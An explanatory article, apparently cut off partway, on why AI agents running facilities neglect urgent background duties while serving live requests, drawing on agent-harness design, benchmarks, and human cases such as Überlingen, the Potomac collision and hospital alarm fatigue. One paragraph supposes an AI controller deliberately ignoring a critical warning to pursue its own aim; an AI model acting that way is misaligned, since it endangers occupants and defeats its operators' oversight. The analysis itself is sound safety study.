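# Attention Diversion in AI Controllers: Critical Background Duties and Live Interactions

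## What is attention diversion in an AI controller?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs and change settings as well as write text. An *AI controller* is an agent that can act on a system, such as a building or a fleet of servers, and is responsible for keeping it running. Its *background duties* are tasks it must do at certain times or when certain events occur, without being asked each time. A controller may also talk to people or work on their requests. A *live interaction* is a conversation or request in progress in which someone is waiting for the controller's next response. *Attention diversion* happens when a controller neglects a background duty because it is occupied with a less important live interaction.

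Suppose an agent runs the cooling plant of an office building and also answers tenants' messages. A tenant writes that the rooms have been warm all week and asks for a day-by-day explanation. The agent fetches the temperature logs and starts to reply. When it has been writing for ten seconds and needs another sixty to finish, the pressure in one of the chillers passes its warning limit. Lowering the compressor's load would fix this, but the agent has only two minutes to do it before a safety switch stops the chiller and leaves the building without cooling for the afternoon. The end of those two minutes is the *deadline*, the latest time at which finishing the duty is still useful.

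### Where the warning waits

A language model takes in a text, produces a continuation and does nothing until it is called again. The software around it, the *harness*, feeds it messages, runs its tools and controls when it is called. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same one.

In the cooling plant, the tenant's message would prompt the harness to assemble a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The model reads the prompt and generates its output one token (roughly, a word fragment) at a time. That output either answers the tenant or contains a tool call, in this case to fetch the temperature logs. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a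 message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control.

The pressure warning arrives during the second model call. The harness sent the prompt for that call ten seconds earlier, and an ordinary loop can't add to it. So the warning sits in a queue while the model writes about Tuesday's temperatures. It reaches the model only when the harness includes it in a later prompt.

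One uninterrupted stretch of model output or tool use, during which the agent cannot see new events, is a *step*. (The vendors' own word, "turn", is less useful here. For Bolin a turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's reply; in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* it is a single round of model output and tool results.)

The harness determines what happens at the end of a step. *Steering queue*, a documentation page for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, describes the main possibilities. By default, OpenClaw holds a message that arrives mid-run until the running tool call finishes, then inserts it before the next model call. It skips any queued sequential calls that have not started, but lets a batch launched in parallel finish. An operator can instead have OpenClaw hold new messages until the whole run ends, or let the newest message abort the run. Aborting is a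 crude form of *preemption*, which means stopping a task partway so that a more important one can run.

An important task's *blocking time* is how long it waits because a less important one cannot be interrupted. In the example this is sixty seconds, and the agent meets its deadline with a minute to spare. But a second tenant may have written before the warning arrived. If the harness delivers messages strictly in order of arrival and that tenant's answer takes eighty seconds, the warning reaches the model twenty seconds after the chiller has stopped. Scheduling theory has exact methods for bounding such waits.

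### Three ways to miss a duty

A building can get warm because a warning comes late, because the agent never checks the plant, or because the agent has the warning but doesn't act on it. Each case needs a different fix, so it is useful to distinguish them.

When no alarm sounds and the controller has to read a gauge to find a problem, the likely fault is failing to check. Since a model does nothing between calls, the harness has to wake it, usually with a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that prompts the agent to check its duties. Conversation often delays existing heartbeats. In Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the signal fires only when the session is idle, any queued user message goes first, and several missed beats merge into one. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a check every thirty minutes by default, which the software defers while the agent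 is replying; it records a plain check that has not yet begun as skipped and waits for the next interval. Giving conversation priority is reasonable for a personal assistant, but in a controller that relied on the idle-time heartbeat alone, a steady enough stream of tenant messages could delay the gauge reading for as long as the messages kept coming. For standing jobs, Nous Research points users to a separate scheduler that opens a fresh session each time.

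A heartbeat only prompts the agent. A *watchdog* is an independent timer outside the agent that raises an alarm or takes over when an expected sign of completed work does not arrive.

Constant checking is too expensive to solve the problem, because every check requires a model call. In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had agents wait for an event in simulated web applications and then respond to it. On tasks extended to forty minutes, GPT-5.4 agents that could only sleep for a chosen time and check again cost about ten times as much as agents with a tool that monitored the page for changes. They also completed fewer tasks, 56% compared with 69%.

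The agent may also stop checking because it has lost the instruction. Every model has a *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, and a long conversation fills it. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request. Suppose the building's engineer told the agent in the morning to read the chiller pressure every ten minutes until a new valve had settled in. By mid-afternoon, a few long exchanges with tenants might have filled the window, and the summary might have left that instruction out. The agent would then miss the checks even if it had time to do them. Even if the instruction stays in the window, the agent has to act on it at the right moment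 while busy with something else. Psychologists call remembering to carry out an intention in this way *prospective memory*.

*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on seeing events too late that is close to the cooling plant example. A language-model agent tutored in a simulation while food cooked in the background, and simulated time advanced as the model generated text. Under the ordinary loop, cooking signals reached the model only after it had finished the current tutoring problem. With one dish on the stove, signals were delayed by an average of about 225 ticks of the simulated clock, and the dish succeeded in 27% of episodes. When the harness checked for signals at fixed intervals during the tutoring, the delay fell to about 5 ticks and success rose to 92%. When the harness delivered each signal immediately and let the model decide whether to interrupt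 the tutoring, the delay was 3 ticks and success was 94%. The model, the dishes and the available actions were the same throughout, so these differences come from the harness.

The results were more mixed with several dishes. Checking at intervals cut the average delay from 74 ticks to 18, but slightly fewer of the time-critical dishes succeeded than under the ordinary loop (72% against 75%). With immediate delivery, 94% succeeded. Even when the average delay is short, a dish can fail if its signal has a narrow window and arrives just after a check.

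In a second test by Li and colleagues, an assistant wrote a long work document while urgent emails came in. Under the ordinary loop, 53% of the emails missed their deadlines, compared with 31% when the assistant could interrupt its writing. But the document scored best under the ordinary loop. Diversion can go unnoticed partly because it may look like excellent service to the person being served.

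Failing to act on a warning is a separate problem, which faster delivery would not fix. The warning is in the prompt, perhaps at the very top, but the model goes on to the next tenant's question, or mentions the pressure in passing and changes nothing.

### Two meanings of "attention"

Saying the model "was not attending" to the warning in that last failure confuses two meanings of attention, one from psychology and one from machine learning. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention in psychology as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and adds that its relation to the machine-learning technique of the same name is not always clear. The technique is a calculation inside transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. At each position in the text, the network gives every earlier position a score, then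 divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials to get weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the contents of the earlier positions. Components called attention heads do this many times for every token, including every token of a reply that ignores an alarm.

A large attention weight on the warning therefore doesn't guarantee that the warning affects the answer. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports a simple test in which fifteen models read a stream of letters and judged whether each letter matched the one a fixed number of places back. The models missed many true matches. The attention heads responsible for the task attended to the wrong place on only 16% of those misses when the target was two places back, and on 7% to 8% when it was three or four places back. On most misses, then, the heads attended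 to the right letter but the model still gave the wrong answer.

In false alarms, by contrast, the attention heads usually did favor the wrong place when a letter had appeared at a neighboring but wrong distance. Even so, a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could tell these decoys from true matches almost perfectly, while the models' own answers separated them little better than chance. Erasing traces of the competing letters helped far more than sharpening the attention weights. These were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, playing a letter game, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for plant controllers. They do show that a model can hold and locate a piece of information without its output reflecting it.

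### Neighboring failures

An agent can miss a duty for reasons other than diversion. A useful test is to remove the live interaction and keep everything else the same. If the agent then does the duty on time, the interaction caused the miss.

Plain overload fails this test. If the plant sent twenty warnings in one minute and each needed half a minute of work, the agent would miss most of the deadlines even with no tenants in the building. It needs more capacity or *load shedding*, which means deliberately delaying or refusing less important work so that important work gets done on time. If the agent could handle its duties alone but not its duties and the tenants together, missing a duty's deadline still counts as diversion, because the agent could have let the tenants wait.

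Lack of skill causes errors, such as misreading the units on a pressure gauge, whether or not anyone is writing to the agent. The agents in *SentinelBench* had nobody to talk to and still completed only 46% to 75% of the standard ten-minute tasks, depending on the model and the harness. Anyone measuring diversion first needs to know how well the agent performs without interruptions. The distinction between diversion and lack of skill is not perfectly sharp, though, because judging what to do first is also a skill.

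Deliberate disobedience would mean that the agent recognizes the warning as more important, has the means and time to respond, and ignores it to pursue some other aim. An investigator can rarely tell from one missed warning which of these happened, but might be able to by comparing repeated runs with and without the conversation. An agent may also neglect a warning because it is obeying a bad rule. If the building's manager has ordered it to answer every tenant within a minute, whatever else is happening, it may neglect the chiller to comply. In that case the tenants have still diverted the agent, but the order is at fault.

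### How far the comparison with a human operator holds

Human operators have neglected critical duties in much the same way, and their accidents are the best-documented cases. The comparison holds only in part, because a model does not tire or get bored, and the thousandth pressure reading of the day can get the same computation as the first. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, do report something that resembles tiredness. Within a single stretch of generation, the models they tested gave less weight to their instructions and repeated themselves more. But the paper uses "fatigue" only as an analogy, and its measurements come from models of 1 to 13 billion parameters writing at most 120 tokens. The effect it describes comes from accumulated text rather than hours of operation, and longer inputs made the models' attention to the prompt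 collapse sooner.

A human operator can hear a bell while typing, but an ordinary agent cannot take in new events in the middle of a step. This may be the most important difference for a controller, and it comes more from how people currently build agents than from language models themselves. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) describe the read-think-reply cycle as the norm, but note that some voice assistants listen while they speak and some coding tools let the user redirect a run in progress. Their own system runs several streams of one model in parallel with shared memory, so that one stream can take in events while another reasons. They tried it on system monitoring, among other tasks, without training the models specially for it.

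Unlike a human operator, a model can also run as several copies at once, as many as the company will pay for. An obvious remedy is therefore to give the chiller its own copy, though the drawbacks depend on the design. Each copy still handles one step at a time in the ordinary loop and has its own limited context window, and the copies do not automatically share what they have read. An agent can start another agent, called a *subagent*, to do part of its work. In Anthropic's software, a subagent starts without any of the parent's earlier exchanges. If the tenant on the fourth floor has mentioned a chemical smell, a subagent watching the chiller will not learn of it unless the parent passes it on. Only the subagent's final response goes back to the parent. In OpenClaw, that response then waits for the end of the parent's current step, like any other message.

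## How do human controllers come to neglect a critical duty?

The best evidence on attention diversion in people comes from air traffic control. Recorders log radio calls, radar returns and telephone attempts to the second, and controllers can often explain afterwards what they were trying to do. Investigators can therefore compare the neglected duty with what the controller was doing at the time.

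### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

He had only three aircraft to look after. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), he could generally have handled that number safely. (The BFU is the German federal bureau that investigates aircraft accidents.)

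Much of the trouble began earlier in the evening. At about 21:15 (all times are UTC), when traffic had thinned out, one of the two controllers on Zurich's night shift went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Controllers there had done this for years, and management tolerated it. The remaining controller had to plan the traffic, instruct the pilots and cover part of the supervisor's job.

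That night technicians were also changing how the center's computers divided up the airspace. The controller did not know that their work had put the radar display into a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert, an on-screen warning that two aircraft would soon come too close. The technicians also needed to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighboring control centers. The controller at first refused because he needed the phones, but he agreed a few minutes later, when the departing system manager assured him that a backup line was available. The technicians switched off the direct lines at 21:23, and the backup line turned out to be faulty.

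The conflict was ordinary. At 21:26:36 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. It reached that altitude at 21:29:50, and its pilots did not report this because no rule required it. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew made their first call to Zurich, from the same altitude. The two aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart, on paths that crossed at a right angle. The controller had several minutes to notice the conflict, and a routine instruction to the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet would have resolved it.

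Then a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen, a regional airport. Neither controller had known about it when they agreed on the break. To guide it in, the remaining controller had to use a second radio frequency and a second radar screen at the next workstation, so he rolled his chair back and forth between the two workstations. Pilots on one frequency could not hear those on the other and sometimes called at the same time.

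He also had to telephone the tower at Friedrichshafen. He tried seven times on the faulty line, asked an assistant for another number, considered passing the message through Munich and finally decided to have the Airbus crew call the tower themselves. The BFU found that the repeated calls "diverted his attention longer than intended" from the other two planes. He could have seen them without rolling his chair back, because the screen he was using for the Airbus also showed the Tupolev and, from about 21:32:38, the Boeing.

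In the last two minutes, events in Zurich, in the two cockpits and at the German control center in Karlsruhe overlapped. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground control and gives the crews of two converging aircraft opposite instructions.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 8 s | A conflict alert goes off in Karlsruhe. Twelve seconds later the controllers there start phoning Zurich. They try eleven times and never reach anyone. |
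| 1 min 43 s | Last moment at which a normal descent by the Tupolev would keep the aircraft the required distance apart. |
| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 s | The Zurich controller, who has now seen the conflict, tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 32 s | An audible conflict alert sounds once in the Zurich control room. Nobody hears it. |
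| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. He then turns back to the Airbus. |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending. The controller does not hear them. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller's instruction came a minute too late to keep the required separation, but in the BFU's view it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The Boeing's crew obeyed it, but the Tupolev's captain followed the controller, although a copilot with no assigned role on that flight twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether TCAS or the controller should take priority.

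The BFU therefore names two immediate causes, the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command. It names the muddled rules for TCAS and the night staffing in Zurich as underlying causes.

The Airbus distracted the controller twice. The first time, he missed the minutes in which he could easily have separated the Boeing and the Tupolev. The second time, he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus, whose crew had called again. One of their calls then drowned out part of the Boeing crew's report. This second lapse may not have affected the outcome. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the BFU doubts that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realized that both planes were descending.

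The controller did not realize that help was available in the control room, where there were a second system manager and a technical expert. He believed that the system manager's shift had ended, and he mistook the expert for another technician. He also had an assistant, but she was not trained to control traffic. He did not call his colleague back from the lounge because he thought he could cope, and by the time the telephone fault became apparent it was too late. The BFU adds that a controller in his position would probably have had to overcome some reluctance to disturb a colleague's rest. The telephone system came back 55 seconds before the collision, and four calls then went unanswered. He very probably ignored them because nobody had told him that the phones were working again.

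The Zurich manual required a controller guiding an approach to Friedrichshafen to give it unrestricted attention, because even a short delay in turning the aircraft can spoil the approach. He obeyed that rule at the expense of a more important duty, but his employer had left him to handle both alone. It is therefore too simple to say that he had his priorities wrong.

Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, finds that the BFU covered staffing thoroughly but said little about how anyone should have assessed the risk of the technical work before it began. Nobody assessed the risk that night because the company's safety department had not heard about the work. Johnson also thinks the Swiss missed a chance to learn from two earlier near misses with similar features.

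### Washington, 2025

At about 20:48 on January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. A year later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

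The controller on duty was much busier than the one in Zurich. He was working both local control, which handles airplanes taking off and landing, and helicopter control, which handles helicopters crossing the same airspace. Each job had its own radio frequency, so the two crews could hear him but not each other. In the 20 minutes before the collision, he was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, but that the traffic became manageable once one or two helicopters had left. He would have asked for a second controller if two more helicopters had arrived. The number of aircraft rose to 12 about 90 seconds before the collision, and he had still not asked for a second controller.

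Two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter's crew about a jet circling to land on runway 33. The instructor pilot answered that he had the jet in sight and asked for "visual separation", which makes the pilots responsible for watching and avoiding the other aircraft. The controller agreed. He intended to warn the jet's crew about the helicopter afterward but never did.

The events in between are a good example of how an intention gets lost. He lined up one airplane for departure, told another where to leave the runway, asked an Air Force helicopter to stand by, cleared the waiting airplane for takeoff and then dealt with the Air Force helicopter and a medical one. Over the last two minutes he and the pilots made 29 transmissions. Much of this work was necessary, since the departing airplane, for instance, had to be out of the way before the jet landed. But no one was calling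 to prompt the warning to the jet, and he had not returned to it when an automatic conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision.

The controller's response to the alert was too weak. He asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, and the crew never heard the words "pass behind". Under US procedures, he should have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving the position of the other aircraft and, where feasible, telling them to climb, descend or turn. The NTSB concludes that such an alert could have averted the collision. It suggests that he asked a question instead because, under heavy workload and time pressure, doing so takes less thought than working out a position, a distance and a maneuver. He was already talking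 to another airplane when the two aircraft collided.

Other people in the tower might have caught the problem. An assistant controller, whose main duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB says she should have left that until traffic eased. This is perhaps the clearest example of the "misprioritization of duties" in its statement of causes. The supervisor had been in that position for more than two hours, and no rule required him to take a break. He did not notice the traffic building, and afterwards he said there had been no need to split the jobs because they had only one helicopter at a time.

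The tower had enough staff on duty to split the combined positions. Its procedures left that decision to the supervisor, who was supposed to consider staffing, weather and traffic, but gave him no method for judging the risk as conditions changed during the evening. In June 2024 the tower had dropped its requirement to record the reason for combining positions. Several controllers told investigators that combining them gave them a better picture of the traffic and spared them from coordinating with a colleague. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the traffic that night warranted two controllers, and it recommended a risk assessment tool for supervisors.

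Workload is only part of the explanation. The NTSB's statement of causes begins with the Federal Aviation Administration, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed the route regularly and had failed to act on recommendations about the danger of a collision. The air traffic system as a whole relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding one another, which the helicopter's crew did not do effectively. The crew were also flying above the route's maximum altitude, because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be. On staffing, the NTSB says only that having a separate helicopter controller "might" have led to an earlier and better warning.

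The helicopter's instructor pilot was also dividing his attention. In the 47 seconds before the first warning about the jet, he reported the helicopter's position, corrected the other pilot's use of the pedals and her altitude, and pointed out a crane. When the warning came, he replied almost at once that he had the jet in sight, although from his position it was one of several points of light near the horizon. The NTSB thinks he probably picked the wrong light. Only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year, so he had little reason to expect a jet from the left. The controller had therefore handed over a duty to someone who was also busy.

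A collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026 resembles this one. One controller was working two frequencies while a colleague handled another emergency. It is too early to count it as a case of attention diversion, because the NTSB's April 2026 report is preliminary and sets out facts without determining a cause.

### When nobody else is calling

A crew can also lose track of a vital duty when they have very little else to do. On December 29, 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami at night when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot. All three of them became involved in examining the light, along with a maintenance specialist who was traveling with them. At some point the autopilot stopped holding the altitude, and the airplane descended so gently that nobody noticed. A chime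 sounded when it had strayed 250 feet, but nobody reacted. The airplane crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people died.

The NTSB's 1973 report attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of flight. The fault that absorbed them was trivial, but while it remained unsolved it evidently held their attention as firmly as a caller would have. The case does not strictly meet the definition of attention diversion for AI controllers, because no one was waiting for the crew's next response.

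### Tunneling, interruptions and forgotten intentions

Psychologists call the Eastern crew's state *attentional tunneling*. Wickens and Alexander, in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management in Synthetic Vision Displays* (2009), define it as keeping attention on one source of information, one explanation or one task for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting the others. Concentrating on one task is not enough to qualify. For example, the seven phone calls to Friedrichshafen would have been harmless if the other two aircraft had been at different altitudes.

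Tunneling can make people miss things that are in plain view. In *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (1980), Fischer, Haines and Price had airline pilots land in a simulator using a display that projected flight data onto their view of the runway. On one approach another aircraft was blocking the runway, and two of the eight pilots did not see it. Eight pilots are too few to estimate a rate, but the result makes it easier to believe that a controller could miss two converging aircraft on his screen.

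The Zurich controller may have focused on the Airbus rather than the other two aircraft partly because its crew were talking to him. Research that the NTSB reviews finds that radio exchanges reliably draw controllers' attention to the aircraft involved and prompt them to update their mental picture of it. After the Tupolev's crew had checked in and confirmed their radar code, neither they nor the Boeing's crew spoke to Zurich for about four minutes, so no radio call drew the controller's attention to the two aircraft that posed the greatest danger.

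Without a call or an alarm, controllers can take a long time to notice a problem. The NTSB cites a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events. Fourteen seconds would have been quick enough at Überlingen or in Washington, but 204 seconds, counted from the Washington controller's first warning to the helicopter, would have ended well after the collision.

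Interruptions also make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people repeat a series of steps on a computer in a fixed order and occasionally interrupted them. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. This was a laboratory task with nothing at stake, and a trained controller has written aids and habits that the participants lacked. Still, most radio calls last at least as long as these interruptions, and the Washington controller was handling one every few seconds.

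His unfinished warning to the jet was a failure of prospective memory. Einstein and McDaniel's *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (1990) introduced the standard laboratory test for this. Participants work on an absorbing task, such as memorizing lists of words, and must also remember, without being reminded, to press a key whenever a particular word appears. The test separates knowing an instruction from remembering it when it is needed, which people usually treat as the same thing. Participants who miss the word can often still say what they were supposed to do.

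People in demanding situations can forget an intention in less than a minute. Einstein and McDaniel found this in *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (2003), a later study with other colleagues and Dismukes, a NASA psychologist who studied airline crews. The Washington controller had to remember an intention through about 90 seconds of almost continuous radio traffic.

When pilots' memory fails in the cockpit, they usually seem to have forgotten to do something. *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* (Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, 2003) examined incident reports that pilots had submitted voluntarily and found 75 memory errors that could be classified. In 74 of them the pilot had forgotten to do something, and in the other the pilot had forgotten a fact or a past event. The proportion is probably exaggerated, because a forgotten action is more likely to have consequences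 that lead a pilot to file a report, while a forgotten fact may go unnoticed. But the difference is so large that forgotten actions would still be the majority even if this bias were considerable.

Dismukes attributes such lapses to skilled people's heavy reliance on cues. A pilot remembers to set the flaps because the previous checklist item brings them to mind. If a radio call arrives between the two items, the pilot answers it and then does whatever the situation demands. Nothing in the cockpit reminds the pilot of the flaps, and the pilot may not even have formed a definite intention to return to them, because the interruption left no time. This fits the Washington tower well. Each new call cued the controller with a voice asking for something, but the jet's crew did not know they were owed a warning, so they had no reason to ask for one.

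### Which of these causes could affect a machine?

All of this evidence is about people. It shows how they come to neglect a duty, but it cannot show how often an AI controller would, and some of the causes depend on having a human body.

Fatigue is one example, though it mattered less in these accidents than one might guess. The NTSB judged that none of the Washington controllers was likely to be short of sleep, but it thought the supervisor's long spell without a break had dulled his alertness. It cites a simulation by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) in which people took longer to notice complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on the task. A model does not tire over a shift, and it has no reason to feel awkward about waking a colleague unless its instructions or training discourage it from asking for help.

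Other causes have counterparts in machines but would work differently. The Washington controller kept his intention only in his head. An AI controller that wrote "warn the jet next" would have those words in its context window 90 seconds later if the harness kept them, though it might still fail to act on them.

Similarly, a person who hears two calls at once may miss one of them entirely, while a harness can queue both messages. But a queued message could still arrive too late with only 13 seconds left, as there were when the Boeing's crew reported their descent.

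The Zurich controller's second lapse could happen without any human weakness. He gave an instruction, saw one sign that it was working and moved on when he should have checked the separation between the two aircraft. An agent could likewise lower a compressor's load, read that the command succeeded and go back to a tenant without checking the pressure. A system that has learned from what usually happens could also make the instructor pilot's mistake of finding what he expected to find. We cannot tell from either accident whether language models are more or less prone to these errors than people.

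The external causes carry over most directly to AI controllers, because they didn't depend on the controller being human. In Zurich, technicians removed an alarm without the controller's knowledge, and the manual gave priority to a less important task. In Washington, a supervisor left two jobs combined and had no method for deciding when to separate them. An engineer takes the same risk by disabling a chiller's pressure alarm for maintenance and leaving the building's AI agent to watch the pressure while it answers tenants as usual.

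## Why do alarms often fail to bring an operator back?

An alarm is meant to bring back a controller who is busy with something else, but it can fail in three ways. In *alarm fatigue*, people answer alarms more slowly or stop answering because most turn out to be false or unimportant. In an *alarm flood*, so many alarms arrive at once that nobody can deal with them all, even if they are all true. In a *silent failure*, the alarm system stops working and the operators take the quiet to mean that nothing is wrong. The evidence comes mostly from hospitals, refineries and power grids, and it concerns people rather than AI agents.

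### Why an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a fault detector on the office building's chiller catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. Suppose also that one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. A million readings would then include 100 faults and 999,900 normal readings. The detector would catch 99 of the faults but also flag 9,999 normal readings, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

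Catching every fault instead of 99 in 100 would barely change this figure. It depends mostly on how often the detector flags normal readings, because they far outnumber faults. If the detector flagged one in 10,000 normal readings instead of one in 100, about half of its alarms would be real.

An operator who investigated the first hundred alarms would have a 37% chance of finding no faults. Any person or program that learns from experience would come to expect the next alarm to be false, and would usually be right. Since one alarm in 102 is real, checking is still worthwhile whenever missing a fault is more than about 102 times as bad as making a check. A check of the chiller might take an engineer a minute, while a missed fault could leave the building without cooling for an afternoon. But the operator spends time and effort on every check and sees a benefit from only about one in a hundred.

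People tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms have proved true, which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described in 1995 as probability matching. An operator who did this with the chiller would answer one alarm in a hundred. Since the real alarms look like the false ones, the operator would miss about 99% of the faults the detector caught.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have some of the best data on this, because bedside monitors can log every alarm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, collected a month of alarms from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The units' 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded signals and judged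 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Some missed alarms are fatal. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counts 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. In one case from 2010, alarms sounded as an intensive care patient's heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. The Joint Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. It also lists alarms wrongly turned off (36 events) and alarms that staff could not hear in all areas (25). Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the count does not show how common they are.

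Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether useless alarms slow people down by filming 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as nonactionable if it was invalid, or if it neither led to nor warranted treatment or a consultation. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition were nonactionable. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window after a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room. The table gives the response times estimated with a statistical model.

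| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the difference between the top and bottom rows came from the slowest responses. In the group with the most nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the critical alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest. But answering three-quarters of them took up to 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest. These long waits matter more than the typical wait when a duty has a deadline.

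The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients or how busy the nurses were. A child whose monitor sounds constantly may well have an overworked nurse, and the workload alone could delay the nurse's response.

A larger study by the same hospital covered 551 hours of video, 100 patients and 38 nurses. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, an even lower share than in the chiller example, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, so they were evidently good at predicting which alarms mattered. Some of the slowness that looks like fatigue is therefore sensible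 triage, though a few of those 50 responses could have been dangerously late despite the low average.

Nurses with less than a year's experience answered faster. They may not yet have learned to discount the alarms, or their senior colleagues may have known better which ones could wait. Response times also lengthened a little with each hour of a shift, which looks more like tiredness.

More recent work shows the problem persists. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) analyzed 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit and found that 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying each alarm by 30 seconds would avoid most of these, but in the cooling plant that would use up a quarter of the two minutes available to save the chiller. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses in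 Germany, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Time at work might matter less than one would expect, but the sample was small and the nurses rated themselves.

### Too many true alarms at once

Better detectors would not solve the whole problem, because an operator may still face several alarms at once. A nurse is often responsible for several patients and has to choose between them when their alarms sound together (*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 2026). In an industrial plant, a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms.

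The standards for plant alarms, ISA-18.2 in the United States and IEC 62682 internationally, set targets for the load on an operator. About one alarm every ten minutes, or 150 a day, is probably acceptable, and about two, or 300 a day, is the most considered manageable. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and an operator should spend less than 1% of the time in one. For comparison, two of the San Francisco beds together produced about 374 audible alarms a day.

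Operators can lose trust in alarms even when a plant meets these targets. If the chiller's detector took a reading every ten seconds, it would raise about 87 alarms a day, well below 150, and about 86 of them would be false. The standards address this separately by defining an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so a detector whose alarms are almost always false should not be raising them.

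The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, is a standard example of an alarm flood. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated it and summarized the events in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. That morning a severe electrical storm upset several parts of the plant, and lightning started a fire. The staff shut down most of the affected units but tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

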